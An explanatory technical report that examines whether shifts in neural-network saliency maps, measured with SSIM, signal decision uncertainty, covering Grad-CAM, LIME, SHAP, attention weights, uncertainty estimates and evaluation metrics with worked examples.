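# Saliency maps as indicators of decision uncertainty in neural networks

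## What is a saliency map, and what does it mean for a network to be uncertain?

A saliency map is a heatmap that scores each part of an input by its importance to a neural network's output. The parts are pixels or patches of pixels in a photograph, words in a sentence, and columns in a row of a table. Researchers compute these maps to find out what a network relied on when it classified an image or predicted a steering angle.

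The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* uses the example of VGG-16, an image classifier with 1,000 possible classes, and a photograph of an octopus on the ocean floor. The network classifies the photograph as "eel", with a probability of 70%. A saliency map for "eel" colours each pixel by its effect on that output. One of the three methods in the chapter puts most of the colour on the animal, while another produces a map that is hard to interpret.

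Suppose we add a little noise to the photograph and compute the heatmap again. The bright region may stay on the animal, drift to the sand, or break into pieces. This report examines the claim that a shifting heatmap reveals an uncertain network. A controlled change to an input, such as this noise, is called a perturbation. The resulting change in the map is called attention distortion, and researchers often measure it with SSIM, a score for how similar two images are. A change in the map, uncertainty in the network, and an error in the decision are different things, though they are easy to confuse.

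### How the main maps are made

The simplest map records, for each pixel, how much the class score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear classifier, whose score for class $c$ on image $I$ is $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$. The size of each weight in this classifier shows how important its pixel is. A linear function also approximates the score of a nonlinear deep network near a particular image $I_0$, and that function's weights are the derivatives $\partial S_c / \partial I$ at $I_0$. A single backward pass computes all of them. The map shows the largest absolute derivative across the colour channels at each pixel.

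A derivative measures only the local slope, though, so it can miss an input's contribution. Take a unit that outputs $\max(0, 1 - a - b)$. At $a = b = 1$, the output is 0 and a small change to either input leaves it at 0, so both derivatives are zero. Yet setting both inputs to zero would raise the output to 1. Derivatives also fluctuate sharply over small distances, because training rewards correct classification, not smooth gradients. SmoothGrad, a common remedy, averages the maps of about fifty noisy copies of the image. Because raw gradient maps fluctuate in this way, changes in them may not indicate that the network is uncertain about the class.

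Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. That layer holds a stack of feature maps $A^k$, coarse grids that record where in the image each learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each grid by the average gradient of the class score $y^c$ over its $Z$ cells, add the weighted grids, and set negative values to zero (the operation called ReLU):

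$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

If two feature maps have weights 2 and −1, a cell where their values are 3 and 1 scores 2·3 − 1 = 5. A cell where their values are 1 and 4 scores 2·1 − 4 = −2, which becomes 0. For VGG-16, the result is a 14 by 14 grid. Software stretches this grid over the photograph, which makes the map smooth and blurry.

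Engineers working on self-driving cars developed VisualBackProp because they wanted a saliency map in real time. *VisualBackProp* (Bojarski, Firner and colleagues, 2016) averages all the feature maps of each layer into one. It enlarges the deepest layer's average to the size of the average from the layer before it, multiplies the two point by point, and repeats the process with the product down to the input. The procedure uses activations but no gradients, and it takes less computation than the forward pass that produced the decision. It also doesn't use a class or a steering angle, so if only the layers after the last convolution changed, the decision could change while the map stayed the same.

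Other methods alter the input rather than examine the network's internals. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covers one part of the image at a time and records the classifier's output. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), divides the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random subsets of them, and runs the network on each altered copy. It then fits a small linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original, and uses the model's coefficients as the patches' scores. LIME also works on text, where it removes words instead of greying out patches.

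SHAP takes its rule for sharing out credit from game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, add the features one by one, note how much each addition changes the expected output, and average over all orders in which the features could arrive. For a set $F$ of features, feature $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

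where $f(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. Suppose the output is 0.2 with nothing known, 0.5 with feature A alone, 0.4 with B alone and 0.9 with both. A adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its score is 0.4; B's is 0.3, and together they account for the whole rise of 0.7. The number of subsets doubles with each feature, so in practice SHAP relies on sampling or on a specially weighted version of LIME's regression.

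These recipes measure different things, so their results differ. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means an identical ordering of the features and 0 means no relation. Selvaraju and colleagues checked Grad-CAM against occlusion on 2,510 images and found a rank correlation of 0.254. They present this as a success because the older methods in their comparison scored between 0.168 and 0.220, but the agreement is weak. A result from one method, such as Grad-CAM or LIME, is therefore evidence only about that method until someone repeats it with another.

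### Why attention weights are something else

Inside a transformer, the architecture behind current language models and many image models, there are numbers that look like a ready-made saliency map. Each token (a piece of a word, or a patch of an image) has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The formula in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\Big(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Big)V$$

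where $d_k$ is the length of a key vector. The softmax turns the match between one token's query and every token's key into positive weights that sum to 1, and these attention weights set how much the token draws on each of the others. Nothing in them refers to the class that the network finally outputs, or to what later layers do with the mixture.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested how closely attention weights agree with gradient-based importance. They used BiLSTMs, an older type of recurrent text model, with a single attention layer. The mean rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. For one negative review, they constructed a second set of weights that moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was" and left the output at 0.01. In a simpler model that encodes each word separately, the correlation on the reviews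 rose to about 0.65. The low agreement is therefore probably due in part to the recurrent network mixing information between words before attention is applied.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, reached the milder conclusion that attention in similar models predicts importance "noisily". According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to both papers that such results do not rule out attention as explanation in general, and they proposed tests for deciding case by case. Transformers also mix information across tokens, over many layers, so there is little reason to expect raw attention weights to be better explanations there. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, describes these weights as a partial view of the flow of information in image transformers. Papers on driving often use "attention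 map" to mean an ordinary saliency map. The entropy of the attention weights, which measures how spread out they are, is a separate candidate for an uncertainty signal.

### Two sources of uncertainty, and the usual estimates

Decision uncertainty is how unsure a network is, or should be, about one particular output. Researchers commonly divide it into aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise inherent in the observations, and epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty in the model that enough data would remove. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) applies this division to vision networks. If a photograph is so dark that a husky and a wolf look the same in it, the uncertainty is aleatoric, and training on more dark photographs will not help. A classifier trained on very few pictures of wolves has epistemic uncertainty even about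 a sharp picture of one.

Aleatoric uncertainty, often called irreducible, is irreducible only when the input features are fixed. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring additional features can reduce it. For example, an infrared image of the same animal might show which label is correct. According to the same paper, someone who knew the true probability of every label for a given input would have no epistemic uncertainty about that input, even if the probabilities were spread over several classes.

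Most estimates start from the class probabilities. The crudest is the highest class probability, where a low value counts as doubt. The decision margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities or, in a yes-or-no decision, the distance from the threshold. Entropy takes in the whole distribution:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

The entropy of the output (0.5, 0.5) is 1 bit, the maximum for two classes. For (0.99, 0.01), it is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.08 bits.

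With two classes, these estimates always rank decisions in the same order, but with more classes the rankings can differ. For example, compare the probabilities (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) with a distribution that gives 0.50 to one class and 0.05 to each of ten others. The highest probability is the same in both. The three-class decision is more uncertain by margin (0.01 against 0.45) but less uncertain by entropy (1.07 bits against 2.66). Anyone who reports that a signal "tracks uncertainty" therefore has to specify which estimate it tracks.

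All three are flawed because they rely on a single network's probabilities, which can express ambiguity in the data but not uncertainty about the network's own parameters, as *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (2019) points out. These probabilities also tend to be too high. *Empirical Validation of Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Skin Lesions Classification* (Fayyad, Alijani and Najjaran, 2023) cites several studies that found networks overconfident.

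Two popular remedies produce many predictions for one input and look at how they scatter. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random neurons; Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on after training and runs the same input through the network $T$ times. The mean of the outputs $f_t(x)$ is the prediction, and their variance is the uncertainty:

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x), \qquad \text{Var}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(f_t(x) - \hat f(x)\big)^2$$

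A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained from different random starting parameters. The ensemble's prediction is the average of their outputs, and disagreement among them indicates uncertainty. An ensemble usually requires several full training runs, while dropout requires only repeated passes through one network.

With an ensemble, we can also split the entropy of the averaged prediction into the average entropy of the members' predictions and a remainder that measures their disagreement. If two networks both output (0.5, 0.5), the total entropy is 1 bit and the disagreement is zero, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. If one outputs (0.99, 0.01) and the other (0.01, 0.99), the averaged prediction and total entropy are the same, but the uncertainty looks epistemic because the members' average entropy is only 0.08 bits and disagreement accounts for the other 0.92.

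Researchers dispute how well the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" fit the estimators they describe. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) reports that aleatoric estimators detect unfamiliar inputs, supposedly an epistemic task, about as well as epistemic ones do, and that epistemic estimators predict noise in human labels about as well as aleatoric ones do. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* that a model's bias inflates the aleatoric estimate and shrinks the epistemic one. This matters for saliency maps because they are judged against these same estimates. If a heatmap signal fails to match one of them, either the signal or the estimate might be at fault.

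### Four things that come apart

An uncertain decision can still be correct. If a network assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two classes for a thousand ambiguous photographs, and the true labels split evenly and unpredictably, it will be right about five hundred times and its level of uncertainty will be appropriate.

A wrong decision is not necessarily uncertain either. VGG-16 assigned 70% to its wrong answer, "eel", but only 50% to a correct answer in the same chapter, "soup bowl" for a bowl of ramen. Selvaraju and colleagues produced a far more extreme case with the same kind of network. Given a photograph of a dog and a cat, the network assigned "boxer" a probability of 0.40 and "tiger cat" 0.1. After they altered the pixels imperceptibly, it assigned "airliner" a probability above 0.9999, and "boxer" fell to about 10⁻²⁰. This decision is close to certain by every estimate based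 on a single output.

Grad-CAM maps computed for the dog and for the cat still located both animals correctly in the altered image, even though the network now classified it as "airliner". This complicates the claim about shifting heatmaps, but the evidence is limited because it covers only the classes that were present. A map for "airliner" might have looked quite different. Researchers therefore have to choose the class for the map before they measure a shift.

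An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data on which the network was trained. The term describes the input, regardless of the network's decision. A network trained to classify only cats and dogs must still divide its probability between those two classes when shown an aeroplane, and the softmax can assign 0.99 to one of them. A photograph from an unfamiliar camera may also be out of distribution but still easy to classify.

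In evidential deep learning, a network outputs an amount of evidence $e_k$ for each of $K$ classes, with the aim of showing when an input is unfamiliar. Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Visualizing Uncertainty* to separate missing evidence from conflicting evidence. The share of missing evidence is $K / \sum_k (e_k + 1)$. For two classes, it is 1 when neither has any evidence and 2/102, or about 0.02, when each has 50 units. The class probabilities are (0.5, 0.5) in both cases. Jeong and colleagues built separate heatmaps for missing and conflicting evidence because, they note, class heatmaps such as Grad-CAM's do not explicitly address uncertainty.

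Finally, an explanation can vary even when the decision is stable. LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same photograph can produce different maps for the same output. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats this as uncertainty in the explanation itself. If such a map changes after a perturbation, some of the change would have happened anyway. Experimenters therefore need to rerun the method on the original input to measure how much the map varies without a perturbation.

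### How to test a proposed signal

The least demanding test is rank correlation with an established estimate. The researcher computes both the attention distortion and, for example, the ensemble's entropy for many inputs, then checks whether the two put the inputs in a similar order. A high correlation is welcome, but it also means that the new signal agrees with the old one where the old one is wrong. If the correlation were 1, both would rank the inputs identically and the new signal would be redundant.

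Failure detection, which is closer to what users want, means ranking individual decisions by how likely they are to be wrong, without knowing the true labels. An evaluator who knows the labels then scores the ranking by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong decision has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, two wrong decisions might have scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three right ones scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong decision has the higher score in five of the six pairs of a wrong and a right decision, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

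Papers also use AUROC to evaluate the detection of out-of-distribution inputs, where the positive cases are unfamiliar inputs rather than wrong decisions. An AUROC for one task is no evidence of performance on the other. AUROC also doesn't measure how many mistakes a network makes. A very accurate network whose few errors are hard to detect can have a lower AUROC than a less accurate network whose errors are easy to detect, and still be safer.

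The risk-coverage curve brings the error rate back in. Suppose that a system acts on its least uncertain decisions and hands the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of decisions it keeps, and risk is the share of those that are wrong. For the five decisions above:

| Decisions kept | Coverage | Wrong among them | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 1 | 33% |
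| 4 | 80% | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 100% | 2 | 40% |

A worthless score would leave the risk at about 40% at every level of coverage, apart from random variation. A perfect score would keep the risk at zero up to 60% coverage, since three of the five decisions are right. A hospital that can have doctors review a fifth of all scans would look only at the risk at 80% coverage.

In all of these tests, the highest class probability is a strong baseline for a signal from saliency maps to beat. The network already computes this probability with every decision, whereas attention distortion requires at least one perturbed copy of the input and two maps. The extra computation is justified only if the maps rank failures better than the probability does or detect failures that the probability misses.

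## Why would a network's focus shift when its decision is uncertain?

The simplest reason to expect saliency maps to be unstable when a decision is uncertain is that the predicted class can easily change. An input near a decision boundary, where two classes tie, has a small margin, so a little noise can push it across. A map for the predicted class then explains a different class. The function the network has learned may also curve sharply near the boundary, which would change the map even if the prediction stayed the same.

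### When the predicted class changes

Take a classifier with two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and two classes with the logits $z_1 = 2a + b$ and $z_2 = a + 2b$. (A logit is a raw class score, before the softmax turns it into a probability.) At (1.01, 1.00) the logits are 3.02 and 3.01, so class 1 wins with a probability of 0.5025. At (1.00, 1.01) the logits trade places and class 2 wins. Whether the map changes depends on what the researcher plots:

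| Gradient map | At (1.01, 1.00) | At (1.00, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the predicted class | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Logit of class 1 throughout | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Probability of the predicted class, absolute values, rescaled | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Probability of the predicted class, positive values only, rescaled | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

The last two rows differ because the gradient of class 1's probability is $p_1 p_2 (1, -1)$ and the gradient of class 2's probability is its negative. Taking absolute values hides this change of sign, while keeping only positive values, as Grad-CAM does, swaps the highlighted and blank parts of the map.

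Researchers disagree about which class a saliency map should explain. Many studies use the true class or keep only correctly classified images. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) uses the predicted class, because true labels are often unavailable in practice and wrong predictions need explaining too. In one example, the image classifier ResNet-18 mistakes a tiger shark for a hammerhead, and the map for "hammerhead" highlights the tail instead of the whole body.

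When a stability experiment keeps the class fixed, distortion measures only how far the evidence for that class has moved, as with the dog and the cat in the "airliner" photograph. When the second map is computed for the newly predicted class instead, distortion also reflects every switch of label. If distortion tracked uncertainty only through these switches, the maps would be unnecessary, because comparing the two predicted labels is enough to detect a switch.

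How easily the label switches also depends on the direction of the perturbation. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) notes that high-dimensional images often lie close to a decision boundary, which is why adversarial attacks succeed. Random noise rarely points toward that boundary, so a confident decision will usually survive it even when an adversarial perturbation of the same size would change the label.

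### Where the function bends

Suppose now that the label stays the same. A gradient map can still change, and a first-order approximation tells us by how much. If $S$ is the class score and $\delta$ a small perturbation,

$$\nabla S(x + \delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $S$. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, use this approximation to explain why small perturbations can alter maps so much. The map moves where the score curves, so the link requires curvature to be greater where the network is uncertain.

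A network's focus might shift because its decision boundary is crooked. According to Ghorbani and colleagues, the decision boundaries of large networks consist of roughly straight stretches joined by many corners, and saliency maps are especially fragile near the corners. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two patients who have similar cholesterol levels and sodium intakes and receive the same diagnosis. Because the boundary near them is crooked, cholesterol is the most important feature for one patient and sodium for the other. A smoother boundary would give both the same explanation.

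Hill and colleagues measure the crookedness of the decision boundary by distance along it. If two points on the boundary are 1 unit apart in a straight line but 3 units apart along the boundary, a similarity of $e^{-d}$ falls from 0.37 to 0.05, and an explanation near one point is a poor guide to an explanation near the other. This measures uncertainty about the explanation rather than the decision. It depends mainly on the shape of the nearby boundary, so the network can be just as uncertain about an input beside a long straight stretch as about one beside a corner, even though the first input can have a much steadier saliency map.

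Scarce training data is the other possible source of curvature, since the function is freer to vary where there are few training examples. In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) hypothesise that boundaries are poorly defined in regions of high epistemic uncertainty and that explanations there tend to be unstable. They test this mainly on tabular data.

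The hypothesis is plausible, but a network's function doesn't always bend sharply where training data is lacking. A ReLU network computes a function with finitely many linear pieces. If we move away from the training data in a straight line, we eventually stay within one piece, where the gradient of every logit is constant. A gradient map can therefore be perfectly stable on an input that resembles nothing in the training set. This matters less for photographs, whose pixel values have a limited range, than for tables with unbounded columns.

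### Uncertain decisions with steady maps

A yes-or-no network might have the single logit $z = 2a + b$ and the probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. At $(a, b) = (0, 0)$, the logit is 0 and the probability is 0.5, so the decision is as uncertain as possible. At (2, 1), the logit is 5 and the probability is 0.993. The gradient map is (2, 1) at every point because $H$ is zero, so no perturbation of any size changes it.

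We could take the gradient of the probability instead:

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,(2, 1)$$

This gives (0.5, 0.25) at the uncertain point and about (0.013, 0.007) at the confident one. The confident map is much fainter, but software normally rescales a map before displaying or comparing it. Dividing each map by its largest value turns both into (1, 0.5).

Even without rescaling, the probability map in this example changes less, in relative terms, where the decision is less certain. A perturbation that raises $z$ by 0.1 dims the map by only 0.25% at the uncertain point, because $p(1-p)$ is flat at its peak. The same perturbation dims it by about 9% at the confident point.

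For a linear logit with independent features, SHAP multiplies each weight by the feature's distance from its average, so the scores depend on the input. But a given perturbation changes these scores by the same amount at every input, whatever the predicted probability.

Something similar happens with many classes. Let $E_k$ be the Grad-CAM map for the logit of class $k$, before negative values become zero. Cai shows that the corresponding map for the probability of class $c$ is

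$$E_c^{\text{prob}} = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k\,(E_c - E_k)$$

Since the rivals' probabilities sum to $1 - p_c$, we can rewrite this as

$$E_c^{\text{prob}} = p_c(1 - p_c)\Big(E_c - \sum_{k \neq c} q_k E_k\Big), \qquad q_k = \frac{p_k}{1 - p_c}$$

The confidence in class $c$ appears directly only in the factor $p_c(1-p_c)$, which rescaling removes. This leaves the map for the chosen class minus a weighted average of the other classes' maps. The weights $q_k$ show how probable the other classes are relative to one another, but not how close any of them is to overtaking class $c$.

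### Confident decisions with shifting maps

Conversely, a simple maximum can make the saliency map shift completely while the decision stays confident. Let $z = 5 + \max(a, b)$. At (1.01, 1.00) the gradient map is (1, 0), because only $a$ affects the output. At (1.00, 1.01) it is (0, 1). All of the importance has moved from one input to the other, while the probability has stayed at about 0.998. The nearest point on the decision boundary is about 8.5 units away, some six hundred times the distance between these two points.

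Max-pooling layers in image networks compute this kind of maximum. If a photograph contains two dogs and either is enough for the label "dog", a small change in brightness may determine which one the map highlights. This redundant evidence is, if anything, a reason for confidence.

Trained networks show the same separation. Ghorbani and colleagues searched for tiny changes to 512 correctly classified photographs that would disrupt their saliency maps without altering the predicted label. They found such changes, and the network's confidence did not change significantly. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* describes these attacks as moving an image along the decision boundary instead of across it. Ghorbani and colleagues also compared the direction that most disturbs the map with the direction that most changes the score, for 1,000 small photographs, and concluded that the two can be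 at right angles. They attribute the disrupted maps to changes in the network's sensitivity, which each map correctly records at its own input, rather than to a fault in the maps.

Another weakness of logit maps is that they can change while the probabilities stay the same, because adding the same quantity to every logit does not affect the probabilities. Lerma and Lucas (2023) demonstrated this in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* with VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16. They increased every logit by ten times the summed activations in the top-left cell of the last pooling layer. The altered network had the same probabilities as the original on every input, and therefore the same margin and entropy, but its Grad-CAM maps highlighted the top-left corner whether the picture showed a football, a maze or a dog. They made this change deliberately, but they think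 something similar could arise by accident, since the training loss depends only on the probabilities.

Probability maps avoid the problem because the shared term cancels in each difference $E_c - E_k$, but they have other drawbacks. If a network assigns 0.999 to one class and 0.0008 and 0.0002 to two rivals, swapping the rivals' probabilities changes the rescaled map from $E_1 - 0.8E_2 - 0.2E_3$ to $E_1 - 0.2E_2 - 0.8E_3$, although the decision is as certain as before. And when $p_c$ is extremely close to 1, the gradient vanishes. In Cai's example, ResNet-18 recognised an axolotl with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$, and the logit map highlighted the animal but the probability map did not. Rescaling such a faint map mostly magnifies rounding error, which could make the map look unstable when the network is most certain. Partly for this reason, an earlier paper, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores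 in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023), suggests that Grad-CAM may do better with logits, although the paper generally favours probabilities.

### How the map and the class score are connected

For one common family of networks, the relation between map and decision is exact. These networks, which include ResNet-18, end in global average pooling, a step that replaces each feature map $A^k$ by its mean over all $Z$ cells. A linear layer then multiplies each mean by a weight $w_k^c$, adds the results, and adds a constant $b_c$:

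$$z_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

Both sums are finite, so we can swap their order:

$$z_c = b_c + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}, \qquad M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}$$

The grid $M^c$ is the class activation map, and the class score is its spatial mean plus a constant. Grad-CAM at this layer gives the same grid divided by $Z$, with negative values set to zero.

The map and the score are therefore related like the lines of a bill and its total, so it is misleading to count a strong map as fresh support for a high score. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) state the identity and make the same point in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* However, the map does show where the evidence lies, which the score does not.

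A small example shows how much information the usual processing discards. The grid has four cells, the constant is −1, and the score is converted to a yes-or-no probability. The last column gives the map after removing negative values and dividing by the largest cell.

| Class activation map | Score | Probability | Map as displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 24, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 0.993 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
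| 4, −4, 0, 0 | −1 | 0.27 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Although the probabilities in the top three rows range from 0.27 to 0.993, their maps look identical because rescaling discards the total amount of evidence and removing negative values discards the evidence against the class. The first and last rows have the same score but different maps, so a map can change while its mean, and therefore the score, stays the same.

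The score can change only if at least one cell of the unprocessed map changes, but it can change while the rescaled map stays the same. For example, if a perturbation halves every cell of the map 24, 0, 0, 0, the score drops from 5 to 2 and the displayed map, which is rescaled, does not change.

Rescaling can also link uncertainty to shifts in focus, because it magnifies noise in weak maps. Suppose two cells of a map hold 0.2 and 0.1, and a perturbation adds 0.2 to the second. The peak moves to the second cell, and the displayed map goes from (1, 0.5) to about (0.67, 1). If the cells held 8 and 4, the displayed map would also start at (1, 0.5), but the same perturbation would change it only to (1, 0.525). A network that has found little evidence for any class will often be uncertain, and its maps should then be weak and easy to disturb.

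Near-ties between features can have the same effect even when the model is confident about the class. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP on unchanged inputs, so the differences they measured came from the method's random sampling. Explanations generally varied more for predicted probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6 than for those above 0.9 or below 0.1. But on one credit dataset, explanations varied more for the confident predictions of several types of model. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the features' scores were so close that small fluctuations reordered them.

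### What experiments should find if the link is real

If label switches produce the link between saliency map distortion and uncertainty, the link should be strong when researchers compute the map for the newly predicted class, and much weaker when they keep the class fixed or exclude inputs whose label changed. It should also be clearest at intermediate noise levels, because very weak noise will switch almost no labels and very strong noise will switch even confident ones.

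If curvature causes the shift instead, the link between uncertainty and distortion should remain when the class is fixed and the label doesn't change. It should be absent from the gradient maps of linear classifiers and weaker in networks with smooth boundaries. If the curvature comes from scarce training data, distortion should follow disagreement within an ensemble more closely than it follows the entropy of well-sampled but ambiguous inputs. Inputs very far from the training data may be an exception.

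Weak evidence is the easiest of the three explanations to test, because researchers can compare the maps before and after rescaling. If this explanation is right, the link between shifting focus and uncertainty should be weaker without rescaling. The link should also be stronger when evidence is missing than when it conflicts, because two classes can tie even when both have strong, steady maps.

To find out whether the map adds information beyond the network's own probability, an experimenter would have to check whether decisions with less stable maps are wrong more often than others made with the same confidence.

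## How does structural similarity measure a change in focus?

To test any of these explanations, researchers need a number that measures how much a saliency map has changed. They often use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which engineers designed to judge how badly compression has damaged a photograph or video frame. According to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues, 2021), it remains the most widely used algorithm for measuring perceptual quality. SSIM can also compare heatmaps, since they are images. But many heatmaps are largely blank and their brightness scale is arbitrary, and both properties affect the score.

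### From two heatmaps to one number

Measuring attention distortion takes six steps:

1. Compute the saliency map of the original input for a chosen class.
2. Perturb the input, for example by adding noise or blur.
3. Compute the map of the perturbed input with the same method.
4. Rescale both maps to the same range, usually 0 to 1.
5. Slide a small window over both maps and compute their similarity at each position.
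6. Average these scores and subtract the average from 1.

At each position, let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the mean values of the two maps inside the window, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ their variances, and $\sigma_{AB}$ their covariance. The score is

$$\text{SSIM}(A,B) = \frac{C_1 + 2\mu_A\mu_B}{C_1 + \mu_A^2 + \mu_B^2} \times \frac{C_2 + 2\sigma_{AB}}{C_2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}$$

The first fraction compares brightness and the second compares contrast and pattern. The constants are $C_1 = (0.01L)^2$ and $C_2 = (0.03L)^2$, where $L$ is the range of possible values. For maps from 0 to 1, that gives $C_1 = 0.0001$ and $C_2 = 0.0009$. The original version uses a window of 11 by 11 pixels and gives more weight to those near the centre. With $N$ window positions, attention distortion is

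$$D = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{SSIM}(A_i, B_i)$$

*DSSIM* (2022) notes that without the constants, SSIM reduces to an older measure, the universal quality index. Two blank windows would then give 0/0, so the constants are needed when comparing saliency maps.

SSIM reaches 1 only when the maps are identical. It can be negative because the covariance can be negative. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) puts SSIM's lower limit just above −1, so distortion ranges from 0 to almost 2.

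### A spot that moves and a spot that dims

Suppose the window has only four pixels with equal weights, and the original map is (1, 0, 0, 0). In one perturbed map, the bright spot moves to the next pixel. In another, it stays in place but is half as bright.

| | Moved: (0, 1, 0, 0) | Dimmed: (0.5, 0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Means | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.125 |
| Variances | 0.1875 and 0.1875 | 0.1875 and 0.0469 |
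| Covariance | −0.0625 | 0.0938 |
| Brightness fraction | 1 | 0.80 |
| Contrast and pattern fraction | −0.33 | 0.80 |
| SSIM | −0.33 | 0.64 |
| Distortion | 1.33 | 0.36 |

The moved spot gets the lower score, as it should. But the dimmed spot has a distortion of 0.36 even though the focus has not moved, so it would be wrong to read distortion as a shift in focus here.

SSIM also barely reflects how far a spot has moved. A map of 100 such windows might be blank except for one spot. If the spot moves within its window, the average is about 0.987. If it moves to any other window, whether adjacent or in the opposite corner, two windows score almost 0 and the average is 0.98.

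Multi-scale SSIM repeats the comparison on shrunken copies of the images. It should distinguish short moves from long ones better, because neighbouring pixels merge at the coarse scales. However, a moved spot produces negative fractions, which multi-scale SSIM raises to non-integer powers, and *Understanding SSIM* points out that the result is not a real number.

### Blank backgrounds and rescaling

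A window that is blank in both maps scores $(C_1/C_1)(C_2/C_2) = 1$. Suppose 90 of 100 windows are blank in both maps, and the spot has moved in each of the other ten, so those score −0.33 each. The average is (90 − 3.3)/100, or about 0.87. The distortion is therefore only 0.13, even though the spot moved in every window that contained one. Averaging only the windows in which at least one map is bright would prevent the blank windows from raising the score.

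A faint haze has the opposite effect. *Understanding SSIM* shows that tiny differences near black lower the score sharply. By the formula, a uniform black image and one two grey levels brighter, out of 255, score about 0.62, but a pair with the same difference near white scores above 0.9999.

If the ten bright windows stay the same and the perturbation adds 0.1 to every pixel in the other 90, each of those 90 windows scores about 0.01 and the average SSIM falls to 0.11. SSIM is therefore far lower for this map, whose focus hasn't moved, than for the one whose focus moved in every bright window. A method that sets negative values to zero, as Grad-CAM does, may leave large areas at exactly zero, while a raw gradient map rarely does, so SSIM is prone to different errors on the two kinds of map.

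Dividing each map by its largest value cancels uniform dimming, but a single stray pixel can then dim the rest of the map. If one new pixel is twice as bright as the old peak, the division halves every other value. A window that held (1, 0, 0, 0) now holds (0.5, 0, 0, 0) and scores 0.64, although its values before division did not change.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, similarly object to the maximum because it is a highly variable statistic. They divide each map by the square root of its mean squared value instead. Suppose a map has 100 pixels, ten with the value 8 and the rest 0. If one blank pixel jumps to 16, the rescaled values of the original ten shrink by about 15% under their method, compared with 50% when dividing by the maximum. Their method also keeps zero at zero, which matters because zero means "no contribution"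 in most saliency methods. However, the rescaled values have no fixed upper limit, so the researcher still has to choose $L$.

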